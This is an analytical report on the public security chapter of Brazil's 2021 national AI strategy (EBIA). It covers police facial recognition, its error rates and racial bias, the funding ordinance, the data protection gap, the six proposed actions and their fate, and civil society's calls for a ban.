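# Public security and facial recognition in Brazil's national AI strategy (EBIA), and the objections of civil society

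## Police facial recognition in Brazil and the making of the AI strategy, 2018 to 2021

The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) adopted Brazil's national artificial intelligence strategy, the Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA), in April 2021. The last of its nine thematic chapters, which the ministry calls axes, deals with public security, mostly policing and surveillance. That chapter singles out facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to verify or find out who a person is. Brazilian police had begun using such software on crowds about two years earlier. The federal government offered money for it from late 2019, and the country's data protection law did not cover it. Organisations that work on privacy and other online rights objected, and the dispute later moved into Congress.

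### How facial recognition works

A facial recognition system first looks for a face in a photograph or video frame. *Revelando rostos, ocultando sujeitos*, a technical note by Fernandes, Branco and colleagues from the Recife research institute IP.rec, distinguishes this step, called detection, from recognition, because detection establishes only whether an image contains a face, not whose face it is. A model trained on many photographs then converts the face into numbers, a step that Pereira (2025), in *Dispersão da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial no âmbito da segurança pública brasileira*, describes as translating facial features into mathematical code. If the training went well, the numbers are similar for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of two different people.

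The system next compares the new numbers with those of the faces on its list, such as people with open arrest warrants, and calculates a similarity score for each pair. If a score exceeds the operator's chosen threshold, the system sends an alert. Raising the threshold reduces the number of strangers flagged, but the software then misses more wanted people whose photographs are old or badly lit. An alert therefore means that two faces look similar enough to pass the threshold, which does not establish that they belong to the same person.

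Facial recognition software can verify a claimed identity or identify an unknown person. *Comentários ao Anteprojeto de Lei de Proteção de Dados para a Segurança* (Lemos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021), written for the Rio institute ITS, gives the passport gate as its example of verification. The system compares the traveller's live face with the one stored for the identity they claim, and the traveller knows about the check. In identification, the system searches a whole database for a match to an unknown face, and the person may be a passer-by in a street or at a protest who never learns of the search. Police can also run the search later, on recorded footage. According to *Reconhecimento facial na América Latina*, a study by Al Sur, a consortium of Latin American digital rights organisations, face matching is less accurate than fingerprints or iris scans. It is attractive because it needs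 no physical contact, so it works at a distance and on large numbers of people.

Wanted people are so rare in a crowd that even a facial recognition system with a low error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones, a problem that does not arise when checking a passport. In an invented example, cameras scan 100,000 faces at a festival, and 10 of them belong to wanted people. The system catches 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false positives, in which it matches two different people, so roughly one alert in twelve is right. Even if the vendor managed to cut the false positive rate to 0.01% without missing more wanted people, the police would still get about 10 wrong alerts for every 9 correct ones. A longer watch list tends to make the problem worse, because each passer-by could be mistaken for more people.

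The errors may also fall unevenly across racial groups. Lemos and colleagues cite 2019 tests by NIST, the US standards institute, in which most systems were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black or Asian faces than those of white men. If half the crowd in the example has a false positive rate of 0.1% and the other half has a rate 10 times higher, 1%, the first half produces about 50 wrong alerts and the second about 500. NIST tested software, not Brazilian police operations, so its ratios may not hold in Salvador or Rio, but they are a reason to measure the error there. Lemos and colleagues add that Brazil has no significant facial recognition industry and buys systems that foreign companies developed for other populations. They think this may well increase the bias.

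Figures on false alarms in Brazil are scarce. *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Rodrigues, 2025), an article for the state news agency, reported on a survey by the Federal Public Defender's Office (DPU) and CESeC, a centre for security studies at Candido Mendes University in Rio. The survey found that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition were based on a wrong identification. Officers can filter out some bad matches by eye before they approach anyone, so this figure is not the error rate for all alerts. The same article describes a false positive from April 2024, when military police took João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer, out of the stands during a football final in Aracaju, searched him roughly and questioned him. They went through all his documents before telling him that the stadium's system had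 confused him with a fugitive. The state government suspended police use of the technology after he described the episode on social media.

### The first deployments

The DPU and CESeC researchers date the spread of the technology from big sporting events, especially the 2014 World Cup but also the 2016 Olympics. Police use on the street became visible in 2019. *TICs, Dados e Segurança Pública*, a text on the website of NIC.br, which administers Brazil's internet domain, records the use of facial recognition cameras in the streets of Rio de Janeiro to pick out criminals at that year's Carnival. *Reconhecimento Facial* (2026), an article whose writers include staff of Rio's military police, gives the same starting date. Sources describe a small early project but differ slightly on where the cameras stood. A researcher interviewed in Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa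 entidades* places them in Copacabana and at the Maracanã stadium, whereas the news site Brasil de Fato places them only at the Maracanã and Santos Dumont airport. Salvador, the capital of the north-eastern state of Bahia, also used the technology at Carnival in 2019, and police there arrested people on outstanding warrants.

Bahia later became the heaviest user, with more than 60 municipalities by Expresso Carioca's count. Among early uses elsewhere, NIC.br's *Uso do Reconhecimento Facial em Políticas Públicas* mentions security at the São João festival in Campina Grande and public transport in Recife. Police were also linking their databases, which mattered because a camera can only find people whose faces are already on file. According to NIC.br, an intelligence centre that opened in Curitiba in May 2019 was meant to integrate the work of thirteen security agencies and more than 70 databases.

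Nobody kept an official national count of the results. CESeC's monitoring project, Panóptico, recorded 184 arrests through facial recognition in 2019, and more than 90% of those arrested were Black, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. The centre's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, has said the real number is much higher than the centre can track.

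### What Ordinance 793/2019 paid for

On 24 October 2019 the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, then under Sergio Moro, issued Ordinance 793/2019. According to the slides of CESeC and DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), the ordinance consolidated the use of facial recognition in Brazil. The text, which Imprensa Nacional (2019) printed in the official gazette the next day, is much broader and sets the terms on which the states and the Federal District could spend money from the National Public Security Fund on fighting violent crime. Article 4 has fourteen headings, ranging from local security plans and conflict mediation centres to ballistics, DNA databases and police station refurbishment.

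Facial recognition appears in that article once, in a sub-item under the heading on re-equipping the police. States could use the money for video monitoring with facial recognition, optical character recognition (software that reads printed text), artificial intelligence "or others". The next sub-item covers predictive policing, along with body cameras and dispatch centres, and a separate heading covers systems that identify people by several bodily features at once. The sub-item on cameras sets no conditions on accuracy or the handling of biometric data. But states had to submit an action plan for approval by the ministry's public security secretariat, and later payments depended on half-yearly reports, with indicators that the states defined themselves. The ministry expected the results to include a fall in the number of open arrest warrants, and face-matching cameras are an obvious tool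 for achieving that.

For 2019 the ministry made R$198,298,674 available under the ordinance, 70% of it for investment and 30% for running costs. The money covered all fourteen headings and the ordinance reserved none of it for facial recognition, so the total is not a facial recognition budget. For comparison, the DPU and CESeC survey traced at least R$160 million of public investment in all the facial recognition projects active in 2025, based on answers from 23 of the 26 states and the Federal District.

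"Consolidated" is probably fair if it means that the federal government endorsed the technology and offered to help pay for it. The cameras in Rio and Salvador were running more than seven months before the ordinance, so it did not start the practice, and we cannot tell from its text how much the states went on to spend on such cameras. The practice has clearly grown. Rodrigues counts 376 active projects in April 2025, able to watch nearly 83 million people, about 40% of the population. Nunes, in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies later that year, gives 442 projects and 87 million people.

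### A data protection law that stops short of the police

Brazil passed a general data protection law, the LGPD, in August 2018. It classes biometric data, including faces, as sensitive personal data. But Article 4 exempts processing done solely for public security, national defence, state security, or the investigation and prosecution of crimes, and calls for specific legislation to cover these purposes. As a result, the LGPD mostly does not apply to police who scan a street for fugitives, though it does apply to a shop that scans its customers' faces.

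Article 4 also limits the exclusion by requiring the data protection authority, the ANPD, to issue technical opinions on the excluded areas and to request data protection impact reports from those responsible. These reports set out the risks of a use of personal data and the measures against them. Some systems serve several purposes at once, which makes it hard to say which rules govern them. Lemos and colleagues point to the cameras that the federal revenue service runs in airports, which can speed up boarding, catch people with open warrants through a link to the Federal Police database, and follow suspects for the intelligence services.

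To fill the gap, the Chamber of Deputies appointed a committee of jurists. Its president, Néfi Cordeiro, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, delivered a draft on 5 November 2020, which soon got the nickname "LGPD Penal". It dealt with public security and criminal investigation and left defence and state security for another day. Two of its articles bear directly on facial recognition:

- Article 42 would allow surveillance technology only where a specific law had authorised it beforehand, after an impact report and with guarantees for the people whose data the police collect.
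- Article 43 would forbid technology that identifies unspecified people continuously and in real time, unless the use belongs to an individual criminal case that both a law and a court decision authorise.

Lemos and colleagues welcomed the restriction but found Article 43 unclear on the most important point, which was what counts as an individual case. Police in Rio were looking for people with open warrants. Each warrant concerns one person, but the article did not settle whether a search for several hundred such people at once is still an individual case. The jurists had not defined "continuously" either. A 2020 Federal District law defines continuous surveillance as tracking an identified person through public places for more than 72 hours, but other states might choose other definitions. The draft gave supervision to the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, because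 the ANPD then answered to the president's office. It did not explain how the two bodies would divide the work.

The draft then stalled. It had no standing in Congress because, as of September 2022, nobody had introduced it as a bill, as Palhares (2022) noted in *Em tramitação na Câmara dos Deputados, o PL 1515/22 é criticado*. In June 2022 the deputy Coronel Armando had introduced his own bill, 1515/2022, and critics objected to how far it departed from the jurists' version. One difference is that the bill also covers state security and national defence, according to DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2022). In November 2022, *Análise comparativa entre o anteprojeto de LGPD Penal e o PL 1515/2022* (2022), by the Brazilian research organisations IRIS and LAPIN, still treated the two texts as the main proposals in the debate. In May 2026 Bill 1515/2022 was still in the Chamber and open for amendments,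 according to the Brazilian lawyers' institute's *Indicação nº 55/2026* (IAB, 2026), which also warns of wider sharing of sensitive data and more leaks. By then, nearly eight years after the LGPD, the specific law it calls for still did not exist.

### How the ministry made the strategy

A federal digital strategy of March 2018 made artificial intelligence a priority because it would affect so many fields, and in 2020 the science ministry (MCTI) made it a research priority for the years up to 2023. MCTI's *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2021) describes three parts of the EBIA's preparation. In 2019 the ministry hired a specialist consultancy, through a technical cooperation project with UNESCO, to study the social and economic effects of AI. As part of that work, academics and researchers filled in a questionnaire whose topics included the use of AI in public security.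 The ministry also compared strategies in Brazil and abroad. Finally, it held an online public consultation from 12 December 2019 to 3 March 2020, which opened seven weeks after the Ministry of Justice had offered the states money for face-matching cameras.

The consultation ran on Participa.br, a federal government platform, where each axis had its own page with a short introduction and questions for discussion. The ministry reports about 1,000 contributions. Antunes and Vicentin count 908 in *Análise da Consulta Pública sobre Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, a University of Campinas study. About 40% came from individuals who named no organisation. Nearly all the rest came in fairly even shares from companies, universities and non-profit groups. Only two came from government, so police forces and security departments hardly used this channel, though they may have spoken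 to the ministry privately. The legislation and ethics axis drew the most contributions, with 28% of the total. On the public security page, where civil society groups set out objections to police facial recognition, participants cited 67 different documents. Across the sectors, universities and non-profits supplied 95% of the references.

The science minister, Marcos Pontes, adopted the strategy by Ordinance 4.617 of 6 April 2021, five months after the jurists submitted their draft. An ordinance ranks below a law, so it could guide federal policy, the role the ministry claimed for the EBIA, but could not supply the legislation that the LGPD calls for. The science ministry also has no authority over the police forces, most of which belong to the states.

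Three months later, the ministry issued Ordinance 4.979 of 13 July 2021, which replaced the April annex with a revised version (MCTI, 2021). The revised strategy has three cross-cutting axes (legislation, regulation and ethical use; governance of AI; international aspects) and six on particular areas: qualifications for a digital future; the workforce and its training; research, innovation and entrepreneurship; use in industry and other productive sectors; use in government; and public security.

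## What the strategy says about public security, and what was done with it

### The case for AI in policing

The public security axis fills just over three pages at the end of the strategy and begins with what AI might do for the police. MCTI cites a study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, which found at least 75 countries using AI for surveillance and public security. The ministry then describes software that can spot a person climbing a wall, carrying a weapon or attacking someone. It says software can also detect gunshots, car crashes or riots by sound, alert the authorities automatically, and rank incidents by urgency.

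The ministry's boldest claim in the chapter is that video monitoring can change public security from "reactive" to "proactive" and make action against crime and mass shootings more effective. The ministry cites no source and gives no example of a city where cameras had that effect.

The ministry highlights facial recognition as a way to identify fugitives "or criminal behaviour" in public places using closed-circuit cameras. The mention of behaviour is imprecise, because an officer can learn from a face match who someone may be, but not what they are doing. Detecting a fight or a gun takes different software. The ministry also cites the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, which traced facial recognition in Brazil to 2011 and counted 47 reported cases, 13 of them for public security.

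Only one number in this favourable part concerns results. According to the ministry, facial recognition led to 10% of the arrests that Rio's 19th Military Police Battalion made between July and October 2019. If that is right, officers acted on the alerts fairly often, but the number doesn't show how often the alerts were wrong. For example, if the battalion made 200 arrests, 20 of them through facial recognition, the share would be 10% whether false alerts had led officers to stop and release 5 innocent people or 200. Telling these cases apart requires the number of alerts and stops, which the ministry does not give.

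The figure does not measure safety either. The police might have found some of the 20 people without the system, and the share can rise if officers make fewer other arrests. Four months of results from one battalion are also a small basis for a national strategy.

### The evidence of bias

The ministry devotes more space to the risks. It writes that the rate of false positives is a concern and that errors can lead to embarrassment, arbitrary arrests and violations of fundamental rights. It attributes much of the bias to training data. In a face dataset from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, 79.6% of the images show white people and 59.4% show white men. The ministry concludes that this "inevitably" made software much more accurate for white men than for black women. Such data is likely to produce a gap of this kind, but its size depends on the algorithm and can only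 be measured by testing.

The ministry relies on tests by NIST, which found more false positives for African and Asian faces and for women. These tests are the chapter's only direct measurement of errors, because testers know who is in each photograph and can count the wrong matches. The ministry does not say how large the differences are, and it has no equivalent measurement from Brazilian streets.

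The Brazilian evidence comes from *Retratos da Violência*, a CESeC report that counted 151 people whom police arrested with the help of facial recognition between March and October 2019, in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba. CESeC had information on race or colour for only 42 of them. Of these, 38 (90.5%) were black, including those of mixed race, and 4 (9.5%) were white.

This result is weaker than it looks because the race of the other 109 people is unknown. The black share of all 151 could range from 25%, if the other 109 were all white, to 97%, if they were all black. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 42 may not be typical of the rest. The ministry writes of 90.5% "of the people detained", so readers could easily apply the figure to all 151.

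The bigger problem is that the 42 cases have no comparison group. They could usefully be compared with the racial make-up of the watch list, of the people who walked past the cameras, or of the people the same police forces arrested by other means. If about 90% of the people on the watch list were black, software that never made a mistake could produce the same figure, and the disparity would come from who gets a warrant. If the share on the list was much lower, the placement of the cameras or errors in matching would be more likely causes. The arrests also can't be counted as errors, because many of the 42 may have been the people the police were looking for.

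CESeC's figure is therefore evidence about whom the early deployments affected, and it cannot establish that the software misidentified black Brazilians more often.

The ministry extends the warning to predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime, and mentions racial profiling and "self-fulfilling prophecies". Its example is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS was 45% more likely to rate black people as high risk than white people, but it is only indirect evidence about the police because it is a tool for courts.

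### The six actions

Before making its proposals, the ministry describes five kinds of safeguard: guidance from regulators, supervision, technical standards, a data protection law for policing, and a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a regulator lets selected organisations test a system under supervision. The regulator does not penalise them for risks the test reveals, as long as they follow minimum safety rules, and decides at the end whether the product may go on the market.

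The chapter closes with six actions. The committee that oversees the strategy later numbered them 68 to 73:

- **68:** establish supervisory mechanisms to monitor the use of AI in public security.
- **69:** encourage bodies that are going to use AI for monitoring to present a data protection impact report beforehand.
- **70:** provide effective means for monitored people to respond to the surveillance.
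- **71:** present reports with statistics and results of the service.
- **72:** draw up a law on data protection in public security.
- **73:** set up a regulatory sandbox on privacy and data protection for public security AI.

Action 69 only "encourages", while the other five actions use firmer verbs. The difference matters little, because none of the six has a responsible body, a deadline or a budget. The ministry was more specific in the axis on government services, where it set a target of using AI in at least 12 federal services by 2022.

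None of the actions bans or suspends any use of AI, not even the live scanning of crowds. None mentions facial recognition by name or requires anyone to test a system's accuracy, overall or by race, even though the actions follow a page about bias.

Some of the good practices that the ministry recommends do not appear among the strategy's actions. The ministry recommends an independent supervisory authority and authorisation before surveillance starts, but action 68 provides only for "supervisory mechanisms". It also recommends three technical standards, which cover information security, privacy management and smart city indicators but not face matching, and none of them has a counterpart among the actions. In discussing the missing law, the ministry mentions the committee of jurists and its July 2020 seminar, but not the draft that the committee delivered that November.

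"Favourable" describes the chapter's proposals better than its evidence. The ministry writes more about harm than about benefit, and its evidence of harm, despite the limits described above, is better than its evidence of benefit, which comes from one battalion in Rio. But the ministry does not recommend a pause. It takes for granted that the police will go on using the technology, and each action it proposes is either a condition on that use or a way of monitoring it. "Conditionally favourable" is probably the best short description, though the ministry had no means of enforcing the conditions. The proposals fall far short of the ban that digital rights groups demanded.

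### Who took on the actions

The ministry set up a governance committee for the whole strategy. It met four times in 2021 and on 1 July approved nine subcommittees, one for each axis. Most public information about the public security subcommittee comes from a follow-up report, the Comitê de Governança da EBIA's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022). The committee's secretariat dated the report December 2022, but the report covers events only up to December 2021.

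Transparência Brasil, a non-profit organisation that works on government transparency, coordinated the subcommittee, with the Ministry of Justice as its deputy. The other members were:

- Data Privacy Brasil, a research and training organisation on data protection;
- LAPIN, a research organisation on technology policy;
- the Igarapé Institute, whose count of facial recognition projects the ministry had used in the strategy;
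- ABDI, the federal agency for industrial development;
- Brasscom, a trade association of information technology companies.

The list includes no police force or state security department. It also omits the data protection authority (ANPD), although the members planned to invite it. The members met on 9 and 19 August 2021, and the secretariat lists no other meetings for that year.

Non-profit organisations led all six actions. Igarapé led the action on supervision (68). LAPIN led those on impact reports (69), published statistics (71) and the sandbox (73). Data Privacy Brasil led those on the means of response for monitored people (70) and the law (72). The Ministry of Justice led none, although it had offered the states money for facial recognition cameras in 2019 and could have attached conditions. This left the design of the safeguards to groups with no authority over the police. Some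 of these groups also publicly criticised police facial recognition, so their membership does not imply that they approved of the chapter.

The subcommittee's six actions were all safeguards, but its objectives start with ethical principles and go on to sustained investment in AI for public security and the removal of barriers to innovation in it. These objectives probably come from the strategy's six general objectives, five of which reappear almost word for word with "public security" added. This seems more likely than that the subcommittee existed to promote police AI. Nobody added an objective about wrongful stops or discrimination.

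The plans themselves were more thoughtful. The most detailed one was for action 71, under which police forces at every level would publish standard reports. These would cover at least:

- which AI technologies the force used, where, when and for what purpose;
- which databases the system drew on, and whether the people in them were victims, suspects or convicts;
- what the system cost;
- how many people it directly affected, and its effect on vulnerable groups;
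- how much of the collected data led to any police action.

The last item is close to the information missing from the Rio battalion's 10% figure. However, the list of minimum contents does not include wrong matches. This is a serious gap, because a force could complete the report without disclosing how many people it had stopped by mistake.

For action 69, LAPIN was to draw up criteria for impact reports on policing, decide how to publish them and train officials to write them. Data Privacy Brasil's work on action 70 would produce a body to receive complaints and a detailed public ordinance on surveillance. Basic questions were still open, including "How to define high risk?", which appears in one of the planned steps. For action 72, Data Privacy Brasil planned to map the bills in Congress and propose legislation for whatever they left out. For action 68, Igarapé would assess the jurists'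 draft, among other things. For the sandbox, LAPIN planned to analyse draft municipal decrees, map projects under way in Brazil, visit existing sandboxes and then run a pilot.

All of this was still to be done at the end of 2021. Each action has the same indicator, "% of execution of each initiative", with no percentage filled in. Other axes also have incomplete indicators, with "XX" where a number should be. The committee made actions 69 and 71 its public security priorities for 2022. These were sensible choices because neither needs an act of Congress, though both need the police to cooperate. The follow-up report came out at the end of 2022 but, because of its cut-off date, contains nothing on whether anyone had worked on them.

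### The plan that followed

In March 2024 President Lula asked the National Council for Science and Technology for a new plan, the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA). The resulting proposal, *IA para o Bem de Todos* (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, July 2024), proposes R$23 billion of investment from 2024 to 2028, much of it in computing infrastructure and business innovation. It has five axes, compared with nine in the EBIA, and none of the five is public security.

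The only policing project in the proposal is ProtegIA, in which the Ministry of Justice and the Federal Highway Police would use AI to manage footage from officers' body cameras. The one-line description does not specify whether the software would recognise faces. ProtegIA was one of ten projects listed as still having no source of funding. The final version, MCTI and CGEE's *AI for the Good of All* (2025), has an annex of 27 "immediate impact" actions, which does not include ProtegIA or anything else on policing.

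Some general measures in the 2024 proposal might affect the police indirectly, including R$40 million for a national centre on algorithmic transparency and R$500,000 from the Ministry of Justice for guides to responsible AI, one of them for the public sector. But the council did not carry over the EBIA's six actions or replace them with anything specific to policing.

The Senate's science committee has to evaluate one public policy each year. On 9 July 2025, it approved AI policy as that year's subject at the request of Senator Marcos Pontes, according to committee proceedings (Senado Federal, 2025). Pontes, who had adopted the EBIA as science minister four years earlier, became the rapporteur, so he was partly assessing his own work.

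The Senado Federal's December evaluation, *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), is nonetheless critical. It treats the EBIA and the PBIA as one policy and grades it on nine criteria. The policy partly meets eight and does not sufficiently meet the ninth, on risk management and internal control. Pontes found no quantified targets, structured indicators, formal division of responsibilities or periodic progress reports. The follow-up report on 2021 is the only exception to the last point. The other criticisms fit the public security axis well.

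But Pontes did not examine that axis, and the evaluation has no passage on public security or facial recognition. Apart from disease surveillance, it mentions surveillance once, in a list of strategic areas where the state should avoid depending on its suppliers. The concern there is technological sovereignty rather than the people being watched. Where Pontes warns about weak risk controls, he names health, social assistance, education and the environment as the sensitive sectors. One of the six recommendations, for rules on algorithm audits and impact assessments, could matter a good deal to police systems if the government adopts it.

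### Whether anyone completed the actions

Probably none of the six actions was completed. The follow-up report lists none as finished, and neither the proposal for the new plan nor the Senate evaluation mentions one. This conclusion is firmer for some actions than for others.

This conclusion is best supported for action 72, because Brazil still had no data protection law for policing in May 2026. The main texts under discussion, the jurists' draft and the 2022 bill, did not come from the subcommittee either.

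The best evidence on supervision and published statistics (68 and 71) is the 2025 study by the Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC. According to Rodrigues, the researchers found that the country lacked external oversight of these systems, uniform technical and operational standards, and transparency in how police forces introduced them. Individual states may have had their own arrangements, but the standard national reports that LAPIN had planned evidently did not exist. CESeC had to compile records of failures itself and found 24 cases between 2019 and April 2025.

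There is less evidence about the remaining three actions. Some agencies may have written impact reports before installing cameras. Action 69 only requires somebody to encourage such reports, so a single circular from the ministry could arguably fulfil it. For action 70, the lack of external oversight in 2025 suggests that no independent complaints body was operating, although the subcommittee had left open the option of an internal one. The last evidence of the police sandbox is the plan for visits and a pilot.

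## What digital rights groups objected to, and the replies

Brazilian digital rights groups wrote a great deal against police facial recognition but very little against the EBIA. There is no known statement criticising its public security axis from Coalizão Direitos na Rede (a coalition of civil society and academic organisations that work on digital rights), InternetLab (a research centre on internet law), Artigo 19 (the Brazilian branch of a free expression organisation), Data Privacy Brasil, LAPIN, the Igarapé Institute or Transparência Brasil. Their published objections concern facial recognition cameras or later bills.

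### Comments on the strategy itself

ITS Rio and the consumer association Idec were among the groups that contributed to the ministry's consultation. ITS Rio submitted *Contribuições para a Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (March 2020), and Idec summarised its submission in *Síntese da contribuição para consulta pública*. The ministry had not yet written the chapter on public security, so the objections on the consultation's security page were to police use of facial recognition rather than to the EBIA's treatment of it.

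Antunes and Vicentin later compared the contributions on that page with the finished chapter. They thought the ministry had dealt only superficially with a data protection law for policing, people's control over their personal information, and diversity among developers. They also wanted a clearer position on whether the police should use facial recognition at all, and specific measures against mistaken arrests. This criticism, the most direct of the axis, comes from a university. In May 2021 Brandão, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), researchers at a University of São Paulo AI centre, complained that the new strategy offered no path to the delicate legal changes needed to combat algorithmic discrimination.

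Data Privacy Brasil did mention the EBIA that year. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021), from September, introduces the strategy neutrally, as a set of thematic pillars for developing AI, before turning to its real subject, an earlier AI bill (21/2020). The groups' other documents have different targets:

- **April 2019, the technology.** Varon (2019), in *A questão das tecnologias de reconhecimento facial para aplicação em segurança pública*, spoke for the organisation Coding Rights at a hearing in the Chamber of Deputies, eight months before the consultation opened. Her examples included failures by British police and the FBI's doubts about its own face database.
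- **2021, the technology.** LAPIN published a report on facial recognition in public administration, which Fundação Heinrich Böll (2023) cites in a booklet for the campaign to ban police use.
- **March 2022, the technology.** The coalition and its allies wrote an open letter for a total ban.
- **May 2024, Bill 2338/2023.** Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) proposed amendments to the general AI bill.
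- **December 2025, Bill 2338/2023.** Transparência Brasil published a joint statement with the coalition and the ban campaign.

Digital rights groups probably had little reason to attack the EBIA. The strategy was not binding, facial recognition cameras were already in use, and some of the most likely critics were drafting its safeguards.

### The letter for a total ban

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* is dated 8 March 2022. The coalition emailed it on 20 June to the jurists drafting an AI bill for the Senate.

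More than 40 organisations and over 100 individuals signed. They include InternetLab, Artigo 19 and CESeC, as well as street vendors' associations in Recife and an association of sex workers in Pernambuco. Data Privacy Brasil and LAPIN also signed, seven months after joining the EBIA's security subcommittee, where they led five of the six actions between them. The subcommittee's other two non-profit members, the Igarapé Institute and Transparência Brasil, are not on the list.

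The signatories made five demands:

1. Every level of government should prohibit facial recognition in public security, including in contracts with private firms.
2. Governments should stop existing projects and help people whose rights they violated to seek redress.
3. They should publish impact reports on each project from conception to shutdown, with rates of false positives and false negatives.
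4. Companies should refuse to supply the technology for policing, and development banks should refuse to finance it.
5. Public defenders, prosecutors and the data protection authority (ANPD) should work for the ban, in court if necessary.

The groups explicitly asked for a ban, not a moratorium. A moratorium makes sense if the problem might be fixed, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede holds that it can't be. It regards constant, indiscriminate surveillance as a violation of rights even if the software never makes a mistake. It also argues that training the software to recognise a more diverse population would make minorities easier to map and follow, and that a government could use that against them. It concludes that even proven benefits would not justify the loss of privacy.

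The point about accuracy is technically correct, because software that confuses fewer people is also better at tracking each of them. How much harm this does depends on whose faces are on the watchlist and what data the police keep. A system that searches only for people with arrest warrants and deletes every other face within seconds is far less intrusive than one that stores everybody's movements. The coalition replies that no technical or legal protection can remove the threat completely, but the same is true of wiretaps and police firearms. To justify a ban, the coalition must also show that the remaining risk outweighs the benefits. It calls the benefits isolated and questionable, so its case depends more on the evidence about crime than the letter's wording suggests.

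Some of the letter's objections are weaker because they concern software that a government could ban while still matching faces against a list of fugitives. The signatories object to programs that sort people by gender or claim to read emotions, and they mention that a court ruled against ViaQuatro, a São Paulo metro operator, for using emotion recognition on passengers.

### Errors and racial bias

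Horrara Moreira, who coordinates the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get my face out of your sights"), told Expresso Carioca that wrongful arrests were the first problem to consider. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025) describes several. In April 2025, police held an 80-year-old man for ten hours as a wanted rapist after a camera in a São Paulo health clinic set off a false alert. In Rio, police took a public servant from a racial equality conference to the station because of another false match.

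Transparência Brasil and INCLO (2025) both describe a woman whom police stopped at a festival in Aracaju in 2024. She was so frightened that she wet herself. The accounts differ on whether police approached her two or three times. INCLO's account appears in its principles on police facial recognition, which the rights group Conectas published in Brazil.

These cases show how serious an error can be, but not how often errors happen. CESeC's list of 24 failures covers 2019 to April 2025, while its count of 509 arrests, reported by Rápido no Ar, covers 2019 to 2022. Dividing one by the other would give a meaningless rate because the periods differ, both counts are incomplete, and the news rarely covers people whom the police release after ten minutes.

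The best reply on bias is that police can reduce it. NIST found large racial gaps in most, but not all, of the systems it tested, so a state could test products before buying them. It could also raise the matching threshold and make officers compare the photographs before they approach anyone. Nunes answers that studies from 2025 still find bias despite technical progress. Both may be right. If the false positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1% for black people and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white people, there would be 90% fewer wrongful alerts, but black people would still be ten times as likely as white people to be wrongly matched.

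However, someone would have to require those precautions. According to Brasil de Fato, Rio's civil and military police each use their own software under very flexible protocols, with no systematic outside control. Better matching also would not change who is on the warrant list. Nunes told Rápido no Ar that the people arrested through facial recognition had increasingly been young black people accused of nonviolent crimes.

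### Surveillance of people under no suspicion

A facial recognition camera must scan everyone in view to find one fugitive. Transparência Brasil calls this a collective "penalty of suspicion" and considers it incompatible with the presumption of innocence. Coalizão Direitos na Rede makes the same argument and adds that people cannot consent to the scan or avoid it.

Police can fairly reply that the presumption of innocence mainly limits how the state tries and punishes people, and that an officer checking a crowd against a sheet of photographs also looks at innocent people. When the list contains only people with open warrants, a judge has already approved each arrest. But the comparison with an officer fails because no officer can remember thousands of faces or watch every station entrance all day, and nobody can search an officer's memory afterwards to find out where a particular person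 went. Privacy is therefore probably a better ground for this objection than the presumption of innocence.

The objection about protest follows from the same capacity. If people expect the police to identify them at a demonstration, some will stay home, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede expects the groups most exposed to state violence to censor themselves most. This is plausible, but the signatories don't provide measurements of the effect or cite a case of Brazilian police using face matching against demonstrators. They cite a UN Human Rights Council resolution of October 2021, which warns about facial recognition without proper safeguards. That wording supports regulation at least as well as a ban. A legislature could forbid live matching at protests and allow it elsewhere, though protesters would have to trust the police to switch it off.

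### The evidence on crime

Governments defend the technology as a way to find fugitives and missing people. Authorities in Rio, where transport companies gave the military police access to more than 1,000 cameras, call it effective against crime, according to Expresso Carioca. Police in Sergipe used facial recognition to detain more than ten people before the state suspended its system, according to press reports cited by Rodrigues. CESeC acknowledges that its count misses many arrests, which supports the police's case because the cameras have led to more arrests than its figures show.

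Nunes presented the most direct test of whether the cameras make a city safer, an evaluation of Smart Sampa, São Paulo's municipal camera network. It used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in crime where a policy applies with the change over the same period in similar places without it. If robberies fell by 10% with the cameras and by 9% without them, the estimated effect of the cameras would be a reduction of about one percentage point. The evaluation found no significant change in the city's crime indicators. CESeC has also said that crime did not fall significantly in Salvador or Rio, according to Expresso Carioca.

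"No significant change" means that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero, and such a test could miss a small reduction. Nunes's slides don't include a margin of error or the comparison areas, and his centre campaigns for a ban. Still, the government is spending the money and scanning the crowds, so it should have to produce evidence of a benefit.

The police also make the good point that catching a murderer is worthwhile even if the crime rate does not move. Assessing this requires knowing how many arrests would not have happened without facial recognition, and for which crimes. Smart Sampa costs R$10 million a month, by Nunes's figure, so each extra arrest would cost R$10,000 if there were 1,000 a month, or R$200,000 if there were 50. The critics give the system's cost but not the number of extra arrests.

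Transparência Brasil puts Bahia's spending since 2019 at R$600 million. This is hard to reconcile with the R$160 million that DPU and CESeC traced nationwide, since Bahia was among the states that replied to their survey. The larger sum may include cameras and other equipment without facial recognition. Until the difference is explained, neither figure is a safe basis for calculating the cost per arrest.

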